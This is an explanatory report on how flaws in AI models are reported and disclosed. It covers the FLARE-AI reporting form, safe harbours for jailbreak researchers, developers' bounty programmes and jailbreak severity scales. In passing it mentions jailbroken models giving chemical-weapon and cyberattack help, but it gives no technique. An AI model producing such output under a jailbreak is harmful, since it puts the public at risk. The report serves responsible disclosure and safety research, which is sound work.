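The system entry has to be precise because the same model can behave differently in an app and through an API, as Fable 5 did in conversations about self-harm. The policy entry shows why the behaviour counts as a flaw. Without it, the developer might reply that chatbots sometimes make mistakes. The tags help staff decide what to read first, and the last tag would prompt the coordination centre to alert other companies.

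Longpre and Appel recommend the frequency entry for any flaw in a model's output. Here the error rate in Welsh is 11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. If the developer tried only ten of the questions, it would have a 29% chance of seeing no errors and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. The figure is also useful for checking a repair. If the developer asked all 200 questions again and Quillby made no mistakes, the true rate would probably be below about 1.5%. Mindgard's published accounts of its image prompts included no such figure.

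To fill in the form, somebody has to ask 400 questions and check the answers. That is reasonable for a researcher but too much for a tourist who found a museum shut, so a developer should also accept reports that leave out how often the flaw occurs.

### From the form to a working website

Myers wrote in *A framework to report AI's flaws*, an article for Stanford's institute on human-centred AI, that the group planned a prototype website and was discussing a pilot of the coordination centre with partners. The website became FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that without it, a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms.

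In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems before designing their own. The forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security reports on Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and only two, Google's and CERT/CC's, had a field for whether the flaw was already public, although the people who handle reports said they needed this information to set priorities.

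FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For the museum flaw, the researcher would answer no to all three and skip the questions about attackers. If the user answers yes to the third question, the form ends the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. This is a good compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and developers, who wanted details.

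The reporter can download the finished report or choose which developers, databases and agencies should receive it. One option is CERT/CC, whose experts review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Together, the website and CERT/CC could do much of the work that the 2025 paper proposed for a new centre.

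At its launch, though, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the design, but this did not commit their companies to act on the reports they receive. Longpre and colleagues had no results yet on whether the system leads to more reports or quicker repairs. They had only watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, and fixed the parts the researchers found confusing.

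### What a researcher risks

A researcher who looks for jailbreaks has to request content that developers' usage policies prohibit. Violating those policies also breaches the terms of service, so the company can close the account or take legal action. Some terms also forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". On a broad reading, even a script that sent Quillby 200 questions about museums would break such a rule.

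Losing an account is probably the more common danger. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said this had happened at many companies. He added that researchers outside elite institutions also worry about their chances of getting a job with the developers they criticise. Companies give some researchers explicit permission through access programmes, but the companies choose who gets in.

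Researchers also face a less likely but more serious risk under computer-misuse law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute security research done in good faith, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear how far the announcement helps people who study bias or bad medical advice, which are not security flaws in the usual sense.

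*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal flaws. It noted that Congress had encouraged bounties and protections for security research but not for research on AI safety. Eight months later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

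On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any company with a programme on its platform can adopt. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI models, including attempts to bypass safeguards, and agrees not to take legal action over that testing. The promise extends a safe harbour that HackerOne introduced for ordinary software in 2022. Many organisations already use the software version, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

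The principles behind the promise are sensible. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or later withdraw protection over a disagreement. It also thinks protection should begin when the research does. If it began only when the researcher accepted a programme's terms or sent a report, the testing that led to the discovery might be unprotected.

HackerOne's guide names no AI developer that has adopted the AI safe harbour. The organisations it mentions, such as General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence, are examples of safe harbours in general. New programmes on the platform get the older safe harbour by default, but a company has to switch on the AI version, so Anthropic's use of HackerOne to take reports is not evidence that it has done so. Researchers can check for the badge that HackerOne displays on the pages of programmes that have adopted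 the AI version.

The protection still has limits. It binds only the company that adopts it, so a researcher who tries the same jailbreak on models from three companies needs a promise from each. It does not change the scope of a programme, so a developer can authorise jailbreak research and still refuse to pay for the results. It does not cover extortion. No company can make it legal to possess child sexual abuse material, so researchers cannot test image generators such as Grok's for one of their worst failures without help from the authorities.

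### What the developers' programmes offer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the main developers' programmes in August 2026. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves and want better terms for doing so, but they quote the rules they object to. The table combines their findings with the payments in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report. "Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

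| Programme | Accepts jailbreaks | Who can report | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Yes | Accepted applicants | $1,500 to $26,000 (2025) | Only with consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Yes | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Yes | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with consent |
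| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, security programmes | No | – | None for jailbreaks | – |

Under the two weapons bounties, researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Keeping the prompts secret is justified, since they might help someone make a weapon. It is much harder to justify stopping a researcher from ever saying, for example, that a jailbreak existed and took three weeks to fix. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher can warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

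Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can manage without such an agreement. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. The company opened the programme after the US government forced Fable 5 offline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this pressure explains the better terms. But the programme pays nothing, even though Anthropic is concerned about a black market in jailbreaks.

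The table simplifies Google's position. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's bounty programme covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines. Reports of the fourth, getting a model to produce prohibited content, go through separate channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels in Google's products and found a thumbs-down button and a form for illegal content. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method or came with any assurance that Google would act.

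SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Companies may ignore such reports for legal reasons, since a company that records a danger and fails to fix it creates evidence for anyone who later sues. If so, a better reporting form will not help much, and lawmakers would have to make it riskier for companies to ignore a report than to read it.

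OpenAI says it aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, and it asks researchers to keep the details confidential while it works on a fix. This is a fair request for an ordinary bug, but a model's weakness may never be fully fixed, so researchers also need a date after which they can publish. Neither weapons bounty provides one, and in Anthropic's cyber programme the date depends on an agreement with the company. The EU's code of practice limits how long publication can be delayed, but only for evaluators the developer has accepted.

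### A common rating for jailbreaks

The episode that took Fable 5 offline also showed why developers and governments need a shared way to describe jailbreaks. Days after the model's release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, but the two sides had no agreed scale for judging whether it was.

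A few weeks later, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The rating combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone can find it. The total sets a minimum rating, which the assessor can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the assessor rates it CJS-0 without going on to the other three scores.

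The rating therefore changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would get a CJS-0 rating today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners to define a common rating. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. This is probably the project OpenAI meant, though neither OpenAI nor the Forum has confirmed it. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called the framework "strikingly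 similar" to Anthropic's draft. It has the same four components, each scored from zero to three, and produces a rating from low to critical. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the system until then.

The framework covers only cyber misuse, so two developers could still disagree about a jailbreak for biological weapons with no common scale to refer to. The components also leave out how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, gives this a good deal of weight. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of ten:

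score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects for which the jailbreak works, and the last is an average score for output quality. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works for three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

The two systems can give opposite ratings to the same jailbreak. One that worked perfectly on every model would score ten with 0DIN, but its capability gain in the Forum's framework would be zero if attackers could already get the same information from a search engine. A coordination centre would want both systems, because the Forum's is better for a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to leave online, and 0DIN's is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn.

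A common scale also leaves open who should apply it. Developers now grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them, often by private criteria, and a high grade embarrasses the company that gives it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and developers to publish how often their leadership overrules the result. That would help, because the Forum's scores leave room for judgement. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a novice can use a jailbreak "with little effort".

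### The case against more open reporting

Publication can help attackers, especially if the model is still vulnerable when the embargo ends. Longpre and Appel accept that early disclosure is more dangerous when several systems share a flaw, so they want the centre to set the delay and grant extensions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. This seems right for flaws involving weapons or cyberattacks. Others may find the same flaw independently, as happened with the one that exposed ChatGPT's training data.

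Sharing reports more widely makes leaks more likely, because a jailbreak report sent to 20 organisations can leak from any of them. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but it has no control over the recipients' security. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, it would be safer to send the full details only to affected developers and a trusted coordinator, and a summary to everyone else.

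Developers may also fear receiving many poor reports. This is a real problem, and paying for reports could make it worse. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 2,000 reports a month, each takes half an hour to check, and 1% describe a serious flaw. Its staff would spend 1,000 hours finding 20 serious flaws, or 50 hours for each. The proposers argue that a standard form with reproduction steps, frequencies and tags makes checking quicker, and that a coordinator could check each report once for all affected companies. If the form cut the time per report to ten minutes, finding the same 20 flaws would take about 333 hours. But careless reporters could still fill in the form inaccurately, so companies would still need people to repeat the tests.

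Another objection is that developers already hire outside experts, who can do more than the public. For example, the private firms that attacked Astra learned which safeguard had stopped them, and government testers sometimes get data a company would never release. Longpre and Appel don't dispute the value of such work. They describe a spectrum of independence, from a company's own staff through contractors to people with no contract, and want developers to cooperate with all of them.

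Contractors give up some of their freedom to speak in exchange for access. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models before release for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that these developers listen but dispute how severe the flaws it finds are, set their own timetables for repairs, and do not guarantee that they will act. A contractor that objects publicly may lose the next contract. An outsider with an ordinary account sees far less of the system but can say what they found, unless they signed an NDA to report it or the developer closes their account for looking for flaws.
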